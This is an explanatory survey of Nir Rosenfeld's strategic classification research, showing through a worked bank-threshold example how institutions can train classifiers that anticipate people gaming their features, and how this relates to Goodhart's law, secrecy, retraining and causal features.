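# Nir Rosenfeld's strategic classification research and its lessons for Goodhart's law and AI alignment

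## Strategic classification as a model of Goodhart's law

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies yes-or-no prediction rules applied to people who can react to them. For example, a bank trains a rule on past borrowers to predict who will repay. Applicants learn which attributes raise their chances, and some change those attributes before applying. The same happens in university admissions, hiring, insurance and welfare programs. Researchers call the rule a classifier and the attributes features, and they study how to train a classifier that stays accurate once people respond to it.

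Nir Rosenfeld, an assistant professor of computer science at the Technion, has published on this question since 2021. He studied computer science and psychology, and he heads the Behavioral Machine Learning lab there. Humans are "not your conventional input", as he put it in *Strategic Classification*, a 2024 talk at Harvard, because they have their own goals and act on them.

Strategic classification gives a mathematical form to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts to use it as a means of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this warning. In *Strategic ML*, his 2024 tutorial at the machine learning conference ICML, Rosenfeld says instead that once a measure "becomes the public's goal, it is no longer a good measure".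 The 1975 warning does not specify who or what makes the pattern collapse. In Rosenfeld's version, as in the strategic classification model, the public does.

### The game between an institution and the people it classifies

Rosenfeld's wording comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which also set up the standard model. Its opening example is the number of books in a family's home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office could use this number as a predictor. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, which raises the number without improving the child's prospects. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, although the parents aren't lying, since they do own the books.

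The formal version has two players. The institution moves first and publishes a classifier *h*, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features *x*. The people move second. Changing one's features from *x* to *x′* costs *c(x, x′)*, and each person picks the *x′* that maximizes

*h(x′) − c(x, x′)*.

This choice is the person's best response. Acceptance raises *h* from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. People whom the classifier already accepts keep their features. A person whom it rejects finds the accepted features that cost least to reach and moves to them only if that cost is below 2. The institution's payoff is the share of people it classifies correctly, where the correct label depends on their original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: the leader commits, the follower reacts, and the leader can plan for the reaction.

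Ordinary training leaves out the second move. It chooses the *h* that makes the fewest errors on past data, which means minimizing the probability that *h(x)* differs from the true outcome *y*. After the institution publishes *h*, however, it sees *x′* instead of *x*, and its error is the probability that *h(x′)* differs from *y*. Even with unlimited clean data, a learner would choose the wrong rule, because the gap between *x* and *x′* appears only after publication and depends on which *h* was published.

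### A threshold of 5 against a threshold of 7

To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an applicant is qualified if their original score is 5 or more. An applicant gains 2 from approval and loses 1 for each point they add to their score.

A threshold of 5 makes no mistakes on past data, so ordinary training picks it. Once the bank publishes the threshold, an applicant with a score of 4 can pay 1 to reach 5 and get an approval worth 2. Everyone else between 3 and 5 also gains by moving up to 5. The bank now wrongly approves this whole group, a fifth of the population, so its error rises from zero to 20%. The score also stops being informative at the threshold, where the bank needed it, because the applicants now clustered at 5 are unqualified.

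A threshold of 7 fixes this. The applicant at 4 would have to pay 3 to reach it, and so does not move. Applicants between 5 and 7 gain by moving up to 7, and those above 7 don't need to move. The bank therefore approves exactly the people who started at 5 or higher and makes no errors (an applicant at exactly 5 breaks even, but a single point does not affect the total). However, qualified people between 5 and 7 now pay for an approval that used to be free.

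*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), by Nir Rosenfeld and Carnegie Mellon's Elan Rosenfeld, proves that the same trick works for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the cost of a change depends on how far a person moves, gaming can raise anyone's total by at most *u‖β‖*, where *u* is the farthest distance worth moving and *‖β‖* measures the size of the weights. (The right measure depends on the cost function.) If the institution raises the threshold by this amount, each person gets the same decision after gaming as the old rule would have given them before it. In the bank's case, *u* is 2 and the single weight is 1, so the threshold rises from 5 to 7. The best achievable accuracy is then the same with gaming as without it, a result that Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) restate in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*.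 Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude, uncomfortably for their own field, that assuming the institution can foresee the response takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law.

This is a little too strong as a general statement, because the proof requires every change of features to have a cost. Hardt and colleagues studied a different kind of cost, which they call separable. Each set of features has a cost level, and a person incurs a cost only by moving to a higher level, such as from 50 books to 100. Moving between sets of features at the same level is free. They showed that the institution can then do no better than to set a threshold on the cost level itself. It loses any other information the features contained, so its best achievable accuracy can fall below what clean data would allow, even though it foresees every move.

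For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm that finds a nearly optimal threshold from labeled examples, applying the same correction of 2 as in the bank's case. For arbitrary costs, they proved that getting very close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function meant to reflect the revenue a spammer loses by changing a message, for example by deleting a malicious link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the spammers gamed only a little and the cost function was partly wrong.

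### What users want, know and do

The abstract of ICML's *Strategic ML* gives its working hypothesis as "users want things, and act to achieve them". Rosenfeld accordingly models users by what they want, what they know and what they do. In the standard model, they want a positive prediction, know the classifier and the cost function, and modify their features at a cost. This split lets a researcher change one assumption and keep the other two. For instance, users of a recommendation service want correct predictions, not just positive ones. Job applicants may know a classifier only by hearsay, or may respond to it by not applying.

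Rosenfeld lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard model. They sort roughly as follows:

- Want: outcomes are binary, and users always want the positive one.
- Know: the classifier is public, and costs are fixed, uniform and known to all.
- Do: users act only by modifying features, they make real changes and do not misreport, they respond rationally, and they respond independently of one another.
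- Everything else: modifying *x* does not affect *y*, the training data are clean, the order of play is fixed, there is a single round, and the institution cares only about accuracy.

He presents the list as work to be done. His slides start with *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and end with a less rational agent, closer to Homer Simpson.

The assumption that costs are known may matter most. Suppose the bank sets its threshold at 7 but a point costs 0.5. Applicants can now afford four points, so everyone above 3 gets through and the 20% error returns. If a point costs 2 instead, applicants can afford only one, and the bank turns away the qualified people between 5 and 6, an error of 10%. In this example, the bank's error grows gradually as its cost estimate gets worse, but with several features it may not. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld proved that for any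 error in the estimated relative costs, there is some population on which a classifier that is perfect under the assumed costs does no better than guessing under the real ones. They constructed that population as a worst case, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not predict a typical loss.

Hardt and colleagues thought secrecy was a fragile defense against gaming, since information leaks and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions. Rosenfeld objects that an institution that hides its classifier from users can no longer predict what they will do. If the bank sets a threshold of 7 because it expects gaming, but applicants don't know enough to move, it rejects every qualified applicant between 5 and 7, which is again a 20% error. In the tutorial, Rosenfeld reports that the loss from opacity can be arbitrarily large, so transparency is often in the institution's own interest.

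Hikri and Rosenfeld later complicated this picture by letting the institution announce a set of possible classifiers without revealing which one it will use, like an employer who announces that an interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Cautious candidates then have to prepare for both, which may be too much work for those who are strong in only one. With the right amount of ambiguity, a linear classifier can become more accurate than any linear classifier would be if nobody gamed. Too much ambiguity discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones.

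The assumption that applicants are rational matters for much the same reason as the assumption that their costs are known. Applicants who misjudge whether changing their features is worth it, or who don't bother, will not respond as the bank expects. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues for a behaviorally realistic version of the model.

Every response in the model is gaming because the model assumes that *x* does not affect *y*. If applicants with scores between 3 and 5 raised them by becoming better at managing money, they would be qualified by the time they reached 5, and the threshold of 5 would make no errors. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) that distinguishing gaming from real improvement is a causal problem.

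### Which of Goodhart's laws the model captures

People use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, can destroy its relationship to the goal.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Selecting the highest proxy values also selects for noise that happens to be high, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy indicates. This happens with every inexact measure, though the harm is often mild. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) attributes the harm to the shape of the noise distribution. With normally distributed noise, the effect is very weak. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal correlate negatively among the top values, and picking the candidates with the highest proxy values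 becomes counterproductive.

The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when someone uses a map of wind speeds to place many windmills and the windmills slow the wind. The adversarial variant requires a second agent who has different goals and acts with the regulator's metric in mind.

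Strategic classification models the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from the (possibly legendary) British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In a cobra effect, the regulator attaches a reward to a metric, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator had not considered, as the parents with the attic full of books do.

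The model largely leaves out the other three variants. The bank's scores contain no noise, yet gaming still ruins the threshold of 5. Scores are not driven to extremes, because people stop raising their scores once they are high enough to be accepted. The model overlaps somewhat with the causal variant, since a gamer sets the metric directly and leaves the goal untouched, but in the causal variant the regulator intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together in practice. An institution that has moved its threshold from 5 to 7 has dealt with gaming but remains exposed to noise and to relationships that break down at high values.

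### The economists' version

Economists have a closely related model of credit scoring. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has worried that borrowers now work so hard on their scores that the scores no longer track credit risk as they used to. Gamba and Hennesy prove a theorem to this effect in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*. Their lender uses clean historical data to estimate how a feature *x* predicts repayment, with an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, and publishes the result. New borrowers then pay to inflate *x*, because higher predicted repayment gets them a lower interest rate. When the lender estimates the model again on the new data, at least one of *a* and *b* is lower than before. The exception is *b* = 0, where the feature never predicted repayment.

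The interest rate here varies smoothly with predicted risk, with no threshold, so the incentive to manipulate does not stop at a boundary. In standard versions of the model, it is strongest for the weakest borrowers. This changes what a far-sighted lender should do. If manipulation comes in one fixed size and the feature is a strong predictor, Gamba and Hennesy find that the lender may do best to post a slope that is too steep. Everyone then manipulates by the same amount, and a lower intercept cancels the effect. If the feature is a weak predictor, the lender does better with a slope that is too flat, which discourages manipulation.

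Goodhart himself co-wrote a version of this model for predictions of continuous outcomes, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). People choose how far to inflate each feature, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. They raise a feature with coefficient *β* and cost parameter *c* by *β/c*, which inflates the prediction by *β²/c*. The statistician can correct the predictions by adding up these amounts over all features and subtracting the sum from the intercept. This is the regression counterpart of moving the threshold from 5 to 7. (When costs depend on the percentage change in a feature, the statistician has to reduce the slopes instead.) People still manipulate their features after the correction, and everyone bears the cost without gaining anything, because the statistician has already discounted the inflation.

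## Training a classifier that anticipates how people respond

A bank with one score and a known cost can work out by hand that its threshold should rise from 5 to 7. But most classifiers use many features, and costs are rarely so simple, so an institution needs a training procedure to find the correction. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) built one from standard machine learning tools.

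### Putting the response inside the training loss

Ordinary training adds up a loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) over past examples and adjusts the model *f* to lower the total. Levanon and Rosenfeld keep this recipe but replace each person's features *xᵢ* with *Δ_f(xᵢ)*, their best response to *f*. Training then minimizes

*Σᵢ L(Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ, f)*.

The model appears twice in this expression because it affects how people change their features and then classifies the changed features. A threshold of 7 does badly on the bank's old scores, but it has zero loss on the scores applicants would present after learning the threshold.

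For a linear classifier, the best response has a closed form, which Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, state for costs equal to straight-line distance. Suppose the rule accepts anyone with *wᵀx ≥ b* and acceptance is worth *α*. The nearest accepted point for a rejected person is

*x′ = x − ((wᵀx − b) / ‖w‖²) w*.

The person moves to the boundary if the distance is at most *α* and otherwise stays put. Everyone who moves goes in the same direction, straight toward the boundary, so shifting the boundary can undo the gaming.

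This formula doesn't suit gradient descent, the usual training method, which improves a model by many small changes to its weights and needs to know how each change affects the loss. Someone just out of reach of the boundary does not move at all, but after a tiny change in the weights they may jump the whole distance. The formula also covers only one type of cost. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore approximate the response:

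1. They replace the jump from rejection to acceptance in people's payoff with a smooth S-shaped curve, chosen because it is the sum of a convex and a concave function.
2. They replace the convex part with its tangent at the current guess, which leaves a concave problem that standard software can solve. They draw a new tangent at the solution and repeat. Most attempts settled within five rounds.
3. They hand the last of these concave problems to a solver that also computes how its solution changes with *w* and *b*. Gradient descent uses these derivatives to update the classifier.

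The method handles any convex cost function. It also allows some non-linear models, as long as the score is linear in the features people can change. In one test, a neural network predicted bankruptcy from a firm's history, and the firm could manipulate only its latest figures. Anticipating this manipulation raised accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points.

The main comparison used the spam data on which Hardt and colleagues had tested their algorithm, with equal numbers of spammers and genuine users, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time when nobody gamed it and about 54% when users did. Under gaming, the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues reached about 69% at best, and dropped to 50% as the true cost function moved away from the separable kind it assumes. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which trained on the right cost function,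 reached about 80% under gaming.

That recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated users followed essentially the same response formula as the training procedure. The result shows that the optimization works if people behave as the model assumes. Another experiment in the same paper shows that anticipating the wrong response can be much worse than anticipating none. In this synthetic example, people could move only along a curve. A classifier trained on the false assumption that they could move freely was 52% accurate, while one that ignored gaming was 89% accurate. Learning the curve from data raised accuracy to 98%.

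### Why the usual loss function breaks down

Training rarely minimizes the number of errors directly, since a count gives gradient descent nothing to work with. A common substitute is the hinge loss,

*max{0, 1 − y wᵀx}*,

where *w* now includes the threshold. It penalizes wrong predictions, and also correct ones that lie too close to the boundary. This favors classifiers with a wide margin, meaning a large distance between the boundary and the nearest example, and such classifiers tend to do better on new data.

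Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, showed that simply putting the changed features *x′* into this formula fails. People change their features no more than they need to, so everyone who moves stops exactly on the boundary, where *wᵀx′* is zero. Any classifier that causes some movement then has a margin of at most zero, and the margin can't help choose between such classifiers. The loss also goes flat, because a person who starts just short of the boundary and one who can barely reach it both incur a loss of exactly 1. Gradient descent therefore can't distinguish them.

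Their solution is to measure distance from people's original features. The relevant distance is how far someone's starting point is from the nearest starting point that would have led to a different decision after the response. If acceptance is worth 2 and costs equal distance, this gives the strategic hinge:

*max{0, 1 − y wᵀx − 2zy‖w‖}*.

Here *z* is the prediction the person wants. In the standard model everyone wants to be accepted, so *z* = 1. The last term then lowers the loss for qualified people, who can change their features to overturn a rejection, and raises it for unqualified people. Adversaries who want a wrong prediction have *z* = −*y*, so the term raises the loss for everyone. People who want a correct prediction and know their own label have *z* = *y*, so it lowers the loss for everyone.

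With the bank's threshold of 7, *wᵀx* is the applicant's original score minus 7, and the correction adds 2. The strategic hinge therefore compares each applicant's original score with 5, the score that actually separates qualified from unqualified applicants. The formula no longer includes the applicant's response, so training doesn't have to solve an optimization problem for every person.

In synthetic tests, the strategic hinge needed fewer examples than the naive version to reach good accuracy, and on harder data the naive version never did. The strategic hinge isn't convex, so gradient descent may get stuck at a mediocre solution. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld later removed this problem by adding a penalty on the size of the weights, measured in a way that matches the cost function. They also corrected an error in the 2022 paper's guarantee for new data.

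### When hiding the classifier backfires

The training methods so far assume that people know the classifier. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, a paper that Rosenfeld co-wrote, asked what happens when people have to guess it from decisions they have seen, such as those on their friends' loan applications. The institution trains *f* and expects people to respond to *f*, but they respond to their estimate *f̂*. The price of opacity is the resulting change in error:

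*err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)*.

This price can be high even when people guess well. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 7 secret and applicants believe it is 6.9. They are wrong only about scores between 6.9 and 7, which make up 1% of the population. But everyone who games stops at 6.9, and the bank rejects them all, including every qualified applicant who started between 5 and 6.9. It also rejects those between 6.9 and 7, who see no need to move, so the total error is 20%. If applicants had guessed 7.1 instead, only those between 5 and 5.1 would have given up, and the error would have been 1%.

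Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a classifier makes it less accurate whenever the share of people whose decision changes as a result is more than twice its error rate when people can see it. Each changed decision either creates an error or corrects one, and the corrections cannot outnumber the original errors. If there are more than twice as many changed decisions as original errors, most of the changes must therefore be new errors.

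Secrecy can also reduce error, which makes the price of opacity negative. If the bank had left its threshold at 5 and applicants knew too little to game it, the 20% error from gaming would disappear. Secrecy can thus protect an institution that has not corrected for gaming, though it usually hurts one that has. Many real institutions have probably made only a partial correction and use a rule that has partly leaked. For the theorem to settle whether secrecy hurts them, they must be able to estimate how many decisions secrecy changes.

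Ghalme and colleagues estimated the effect of opacity using 20,222 loan applications from the peer-to-peer lending platform Prosper, with simulated applicants who learned the lender's rule from a sample of past decisions. Opacity reduced the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Much of the harm fell on applicants. With small samples, the lender rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved had they known the rule. Because people learn from their contacts, this puts poorly connected applicants at a disadvantage.

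### Committing to one classifier when costs are uncertain

Publishing a classifier does not reveal to the institution what it costs people to respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's theorem on misjudged costs relies on a worst-case population, but they also analyzed a more ordinary one, with two equally large groups whose features follow normal distributions. Wrong cost estimates still did serious harm, especially with many features. Errors about features that cost little to change matter most, because people can change those features a lot, and a small error in the cost becomes a large error in how far people are expected to move.

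An institution can also fail by setting a high bar as a precaution, on the assumption that gaming is easy. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that such a bar shuts out qualified people who find it too hard to reach.

They propose that the institution specify a range of plausible costs and choose the classifier whose worst error over that range is smallest. Suppose the bank knows only that a point costs between 0.5 and 2, so applicants can add between one and four points. A threshold of 7 could have an error as high as 20%. A threshold of 7.5 limits the error to 15% at either extreme, but if a point actually costs 1, its error is 5%, while a threshold of 7 would make no errors.

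For linear classifiers, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld give two efficient algorithms that provably approach the best worst-case value of the strategic hinge loss. The guarantee holds only if the true cost lies within the chosen range, and it weakens as the range widens. Levanon and Rosenfeld had tried the same idea in 2021, in a small simulation where the true costs were a quarter of the estimate. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy, and training for the worst case gave 91%.

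### What flexible models can no longer do

With a linear classifier and distance-based costs, the institution can in principle recover all the accuracy it would otherwise lose to gaming. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld proved that this does not extend to non-linear classifiers. Neural networks and several other model classes are universal approximators, so with enough capacity they can match practically any decision boundary, but these models lose that ability once people respond to the classifier.

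The reason is that an institution that accepts one score also accepts everyone who can reach it. Suppose that only applicants with scores between 4.5 and 5.5 repay their loans. On clean data, a flexible model could pick out exactly this group. But if applicants can move their scores by up to two points, accepting even a single score attracts everyone within two points of it. To approve all the good applicants, the bank would have to approve a band four points wide, and three quarters of the people in it would not repay. The bank does best by rejecting everyone, which misclassifies only the 10% of applicants who would repay.

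The same effect rounds off corners in the boundary. If the published boundary bends toward the accepted side with curvature *κ*, the boundary after people respond has curvature *κ/(1 + ακ)*, which can never exceed 1/*α*. The boundary loses more detail when people can move further. In some constructed populations, accuracy falls from 100% to what the institution would get by always predicting the more common label.

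These are limits on the best possible classifier, so better training cannot remove them. They don't make linear models preferable, however. In simulations with two overlapping groups, the best unrestricted classifier lost accuracy as people became able to move further, but it still clearly beat the best linear one when the overlap was heavy. Gaming may also help flexible models, because it can erase the fine detail that lets them overfit their training data.

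Such models are also hard to train. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) introduces an algorithm that accounts for how changing the model changes people's responses. In tests on linear models and one standard type of neural network, it was consistently more accurate than the alternatives when people gamed the model.

### Retraining instead of anticipating

Performative prediction is a different approach, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 as a general theory of models that change the data they are applied to. Strategic classification is a special case. The institution does not need to know why the data change. It can deploy a model, collect the resulting data, retrain on them and repeat.

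Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the theory. Let *D(θ)* be the distribution of data after the institution deploys a model with parameters *θ*, and let *Risk(θ, D)* be that model's average loss on distribution *D*. A model is stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces:

*θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))*.

A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it would itself produce:

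*θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))*.

Retraining stops only at stable models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these to echo chambers, because the data the institution sees give it no reason to change its model, even if a better one exists.

Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 5, can move it in steps of 0.1, keeps its current threshold if there is a tie, and learns the true label of every applicant, including those it rejected. After the first deployment, it finds a fifth of the population clustered at exactly 5, all unqualified. If no one responded to the change, raising the threshold to 5.1 would exclude them and wrongly reject only the 1% between 5 and 5.1. But when the bank raises it, the cluster moves to 5.1, and the error is 19%. Each time the bank retrains after that, the error falls by one more point.

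The process stops at 6. The cluster now consists of people who started between 4 and 6, half of them qualified. Excluding them would create as many errors as it removed, and the bank would also lose the qualified applicants between 6 and 6.1. So the bank stays at 6, with an error of 10%, although a threshold of 7 would make no errors. The bank can't see this in its data, where a threshold of 7 appears to wrongly reject a fifth of the population. That error would disappear only after the bank deployed that threshold and the qualified applicants moved up to 7.

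There is a condition under which retraining reliably converges. It needs a loss that curves upward around its minimum with strength at least *γ* (strong convexity) and whose gradient changes by at most *β* per unit change in the data. It also needs the data to shift by at most *ε* per unit change in the model. If

*ε < γ/β*,

retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ/γ*. Roughly, people must react weakly enough that each correction outweighs the shift it causes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee lapses if any of these assumptions fails. The bank's example fails the convexity assumption, since it counts errors, and it has several stable thresholds, including both 6 and 7.

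Convergence is little evidence that a model is good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model is the worst of all models. This can happen even when *ε* is below *γ/β*, in which case retraining would reliably lead the institution to that model.

Retraining needs no cost function and no theory of what people want, which is a serious advantage because anticipation can fail badly when its model of users is wrong. Retraining can also deal with reactions that have nothing to do with gaming, as when a traffic app predicts a clear road and drivers fill it. But the theory also has limits. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the outcome, but are often undesirable.

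Rosenfeld objects that every deployment is a social experiment. In the example, the bank tries ten thresholds on the public before settling on an eleventh, and its errors deny no one a fair chance only because it starts too low. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list settings where such trials are hard to justify. Repeated changes in financial regulation may be too costly or impossible, experimenting with tests in education may be unethical, and a single bad round in conservation could do great harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that deployments can be expensive and describe a variant that collects more data between them, so it needs fewer deployments but more data overall.

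The choice therefore depends on which mistakes the institution can tolerate. A spam filter can easily be retrained often, and spammers are unlikely to reveal their budgets. A welfare agency that changes its eligibility rule only once every several years has more reason to estimate costs in advance and plan for a range of them.

### Simulated users and a field experiment

Most of the evidence for anticipation is semi-synthetic. The features and labels in the spam, credit and loan data come from real people, but a formula generates the responses, because past data cannot show how people would have reacted to a classifier that nobody had deployed. The accuracy figures therefore depend on the behavioral assumptions that most need testing. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, whose experiments are entirely synthetic, name evaluation on real humans as future work.

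*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, reports a large field experiment in Kenya. The researchers offered people rewards that depended on how they used their smartphones, and used the reactions to estimate the cost of manipulating different behaviors. Decision rules that accounted for these costs outperformed rules from standard training when people had an incentive to game them. This supports the central idea of strategic classification with real responses, and shows that an institution can measure costs before it commits to a rule. The experiment does not test Levanon and Rosenfeld's algorithm, and people may put far more effort into gaming a decision about a loan or a job than into earning a small reward.

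## Telling gaming from improvement and choosing what to optimize

When an applicant raises their score from 4 to 5, the bank cannot tell from past data whether this is gaming or improvement. The score might count open accounts, which anyone can increase without becoming a safer borrower, or it might measure savings, which help people repay. In both cases, past applicants with scores of 5 or more repaid and the rest did not, so the difference appears only once people respond to the rule.

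So far, applicants would spend at most 2 to get approved. The table adds a case where they would spend up to 4, perhaps because the loans became more attractive.

| Threshold | Budget | Error if people game the score | Error if a higher score makes people qualified | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 70% |
| 7 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| 7 | 4 | 20% | 0% | 70% |

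If applicants game the score, the bank has to know their budget. With the threshold of 7, doubling the budget to 4 brings back the 20% error, just as halving the cost of a point does. If a higher score really makes people qualified, the threshold of 5 makes no errors at either budget.

The threshold of 7 makes no errors in that case either. But at the original budget it approves 50% of applicants instead of 70%, because people between 3 and 5 can't reach it and so never become qualified. Both rules are perfectly accurate, so a bank that judges them only by accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that turns a fifth of the population into good borrowers.

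### Why past data cannot settle the question

A causal feature affects the outcome, as savings do here. A spurious feature predicts the outcome without affecting it, often because the two have a common cause. Miller, Milli and Hardt showed that an institution has to learn which features are causal if it wants to encourage improvement. Rosenfeld sums up their result by calling the causal version of strategic classification "as hard as causal inference".

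He measures improvement as

*E[p(y | do(x′)) − p(y | x)]*,

the average change in people's chance of a good outcome when they change their features from *x* to *x′*. The *do* indicates that people have acquired the features *x′*, as opposed to having had them all along. An institution can estimate *p(y | x)* from past data, but not the other term, because people who always had large savings may differ in other ways from people who have just built them up. The average can also be negative, for instance if applicants take on debt to look more creditworthy.

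In *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which the tutorial summarizes, Horowitz and Rosenfeld worked out what this means for training. If a classifier uses only causal features, people's responses cause a covariate shift, in which the mix of features changes but people with given features repay as often as before. If it uses only spurious features, people game them, which changes how those features relate to the outcome. If it uses both, the two shifts occur together and interact. Rosenfeld's advice is to "choose your battles", because an institution's choice of features determines which shift it will face.

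### Causal features and larger budgets

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which Rosenfeld co-wrote, shows when a classifier restricted to causal features is the best choice. In its causal graph, causal features affect the outcome, and a hidden variable affects both the outcome and the spurious features. In the paper's loan example, income affects repayment, while education only predicts it, because socioeconomic status influences both education and repayment.

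Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, some causal classifier makes no errors once people's budget is large enough, and the same classifier remains perfect at every larger budget. To see why, suppose the bank's score measures savings, but the bank can't see whether an applicant has family who would help in an emergency. Applicants with such support repay if their score is at least 5, and those without it need at least a 6. The bank therefore can't tell from a score between 5 and 6 whether an applicant will repay.

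If the bank sets its threshold at 6, it demands more than some applicants need. But with a budget of at least 1, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 6, where they repay with or without family support. Anyone who stays below 6 started below 5 and would default either way. The bank makes no errors, and a larger budget only lets more people move up and become qualified. If the bank also used education, it would predict better on past data, since education is correlated with family support. But some applicants would then spend their budget on a credential that doesn't help them repay.

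The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden variable fully determine the outcome, with nothing left to chance.
- Each causal feature works in one direction (more savings never hurt, for example), whatever the value of the hidden variable, and its effect has no sudden jumps.
- Anyone in the ambiguous range can reach a point where a good outcome is certain, by a change of limited size.
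- The cost of a change depends only on how far a person moves.

Góis and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded ambiguous range and achievable effort is a limitation. In many real decisions, no amount of saving makes repayment certain. The theorem also shows only that a perfect causal classifier exists. To find it, the bank would have to know where the ambiguous range ends, which depends on a variable it can't see.

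The causal classifier can be the best linear classifier at a smaller budget than the theorem requires. In one example from the paper, the ambiguous range is 0.5 wide, so the guarantee starts at a budget of 0.5. But the same causal classifier is the best linear one once the budget reaches 1/3, although it still makes some errors there. Just below 1/3, the best linear classifier uses the spurious feature, so the best choice changes abruptly at that point.

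### When chance also plays a part

Góis and colleagues also analyze the case where outcomes are partly random and the institution trains only on data from before people respond. They split the classifier's cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily, into three parts: information the classifier lacks, randomness no classifier could predict, and transfer error. Transfer error is the extra loss from applying a relationship learned on old data to people who have since changed their features.

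A causal classifier has no transfer error, because the link between causal features and the outcome stays the same when people move. Its total loss is at most

*H(U) + H(Y | X)*,

where *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, *U* is the hidden variable and *X* the observed features. This bound is loose. If the hidden variable has two values, the bound can be as high as 2 bits, while a rule that predicts 50% for everyone never loses more than 1 bit. The absence of transfer error is the more useful result.

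Transfer error has no upper limit for a classifier that uses spurious features. People who change their features stop as soon as they reach the predicted probability of repayment that the bank requires. If the bank requires 99%, it predicts 99% for everyone who changed their features to qualify. Each default among them then adds 6.6 bits of log loss, and a stricter requirement would make that loss larger.

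The result assumes a causal graph in which the hidden variable does not affect the causal features. In the loan example, though, socioeconomic status surely influences income as well as education. Part of the link between income and repayment would then be spurious too, and a classifier that used only income could still have transfer error. The zero-error theorem doesn't have this problem, since its classifier accepts only people who would succeed whatever the value of the hidden variable.

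Simulations agree with the theory. As people's budget for changing their features grew, the best classifier's weight on the spurious feature shrank, eventually to zero. When people had a larger budget than the institution had trained for, classifiers that used the spurious feature got worse, while the causal one stayed optimal. The causal classifier had a large advantage when the spurious feature was much easier to change than the causal one. It had a slight disadvantage when the causal feature was much easier to change, because people had little reason to game and the spurious feature remained informative.

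The researchers repeated the tests with incomes and ages from a public credit dataset, treating income as causal and age as spurious, and found the same pattern. They still had to generate the hidden variable and the repayments, since no dataset records what would have happened if an applicant had earned more. The simulations therefore check the mathematics on data built to fit the assumed causal graph.

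### When applicants gain too

If people care only about being approved, they lose on average when an institution starts to anticipate their responses, because it sets a higher bar. Góis and colleagues prove this for sufficiently flexible classifiers. But an undeserved approval can hurt the person who gets it, as when a borrower defaults and loses their home. Let *δ* be the value of an approval and *δ₂* the later loss if the person turns out not to be qualified. People then gain on average only if

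*δ₂ > (C + δL) / S*.

Here *C* is the increase in what people spend on changing their features, *L* is the share of people who lose an approval, and *S* is the share who would have been wrongly approved before and no longer are.

In the gaming case, raising the bank's threshold from 5 to 7 leaves total spending unchanged, so *C* is 0. The people between 3 and 5 lose their undeserved approvals, so *L* and *S* are both 0.2. With *δ* = 2, applicants gain on average only if the damage from an undeserved loan exceeds 2, which would make the loan worse than no loan.

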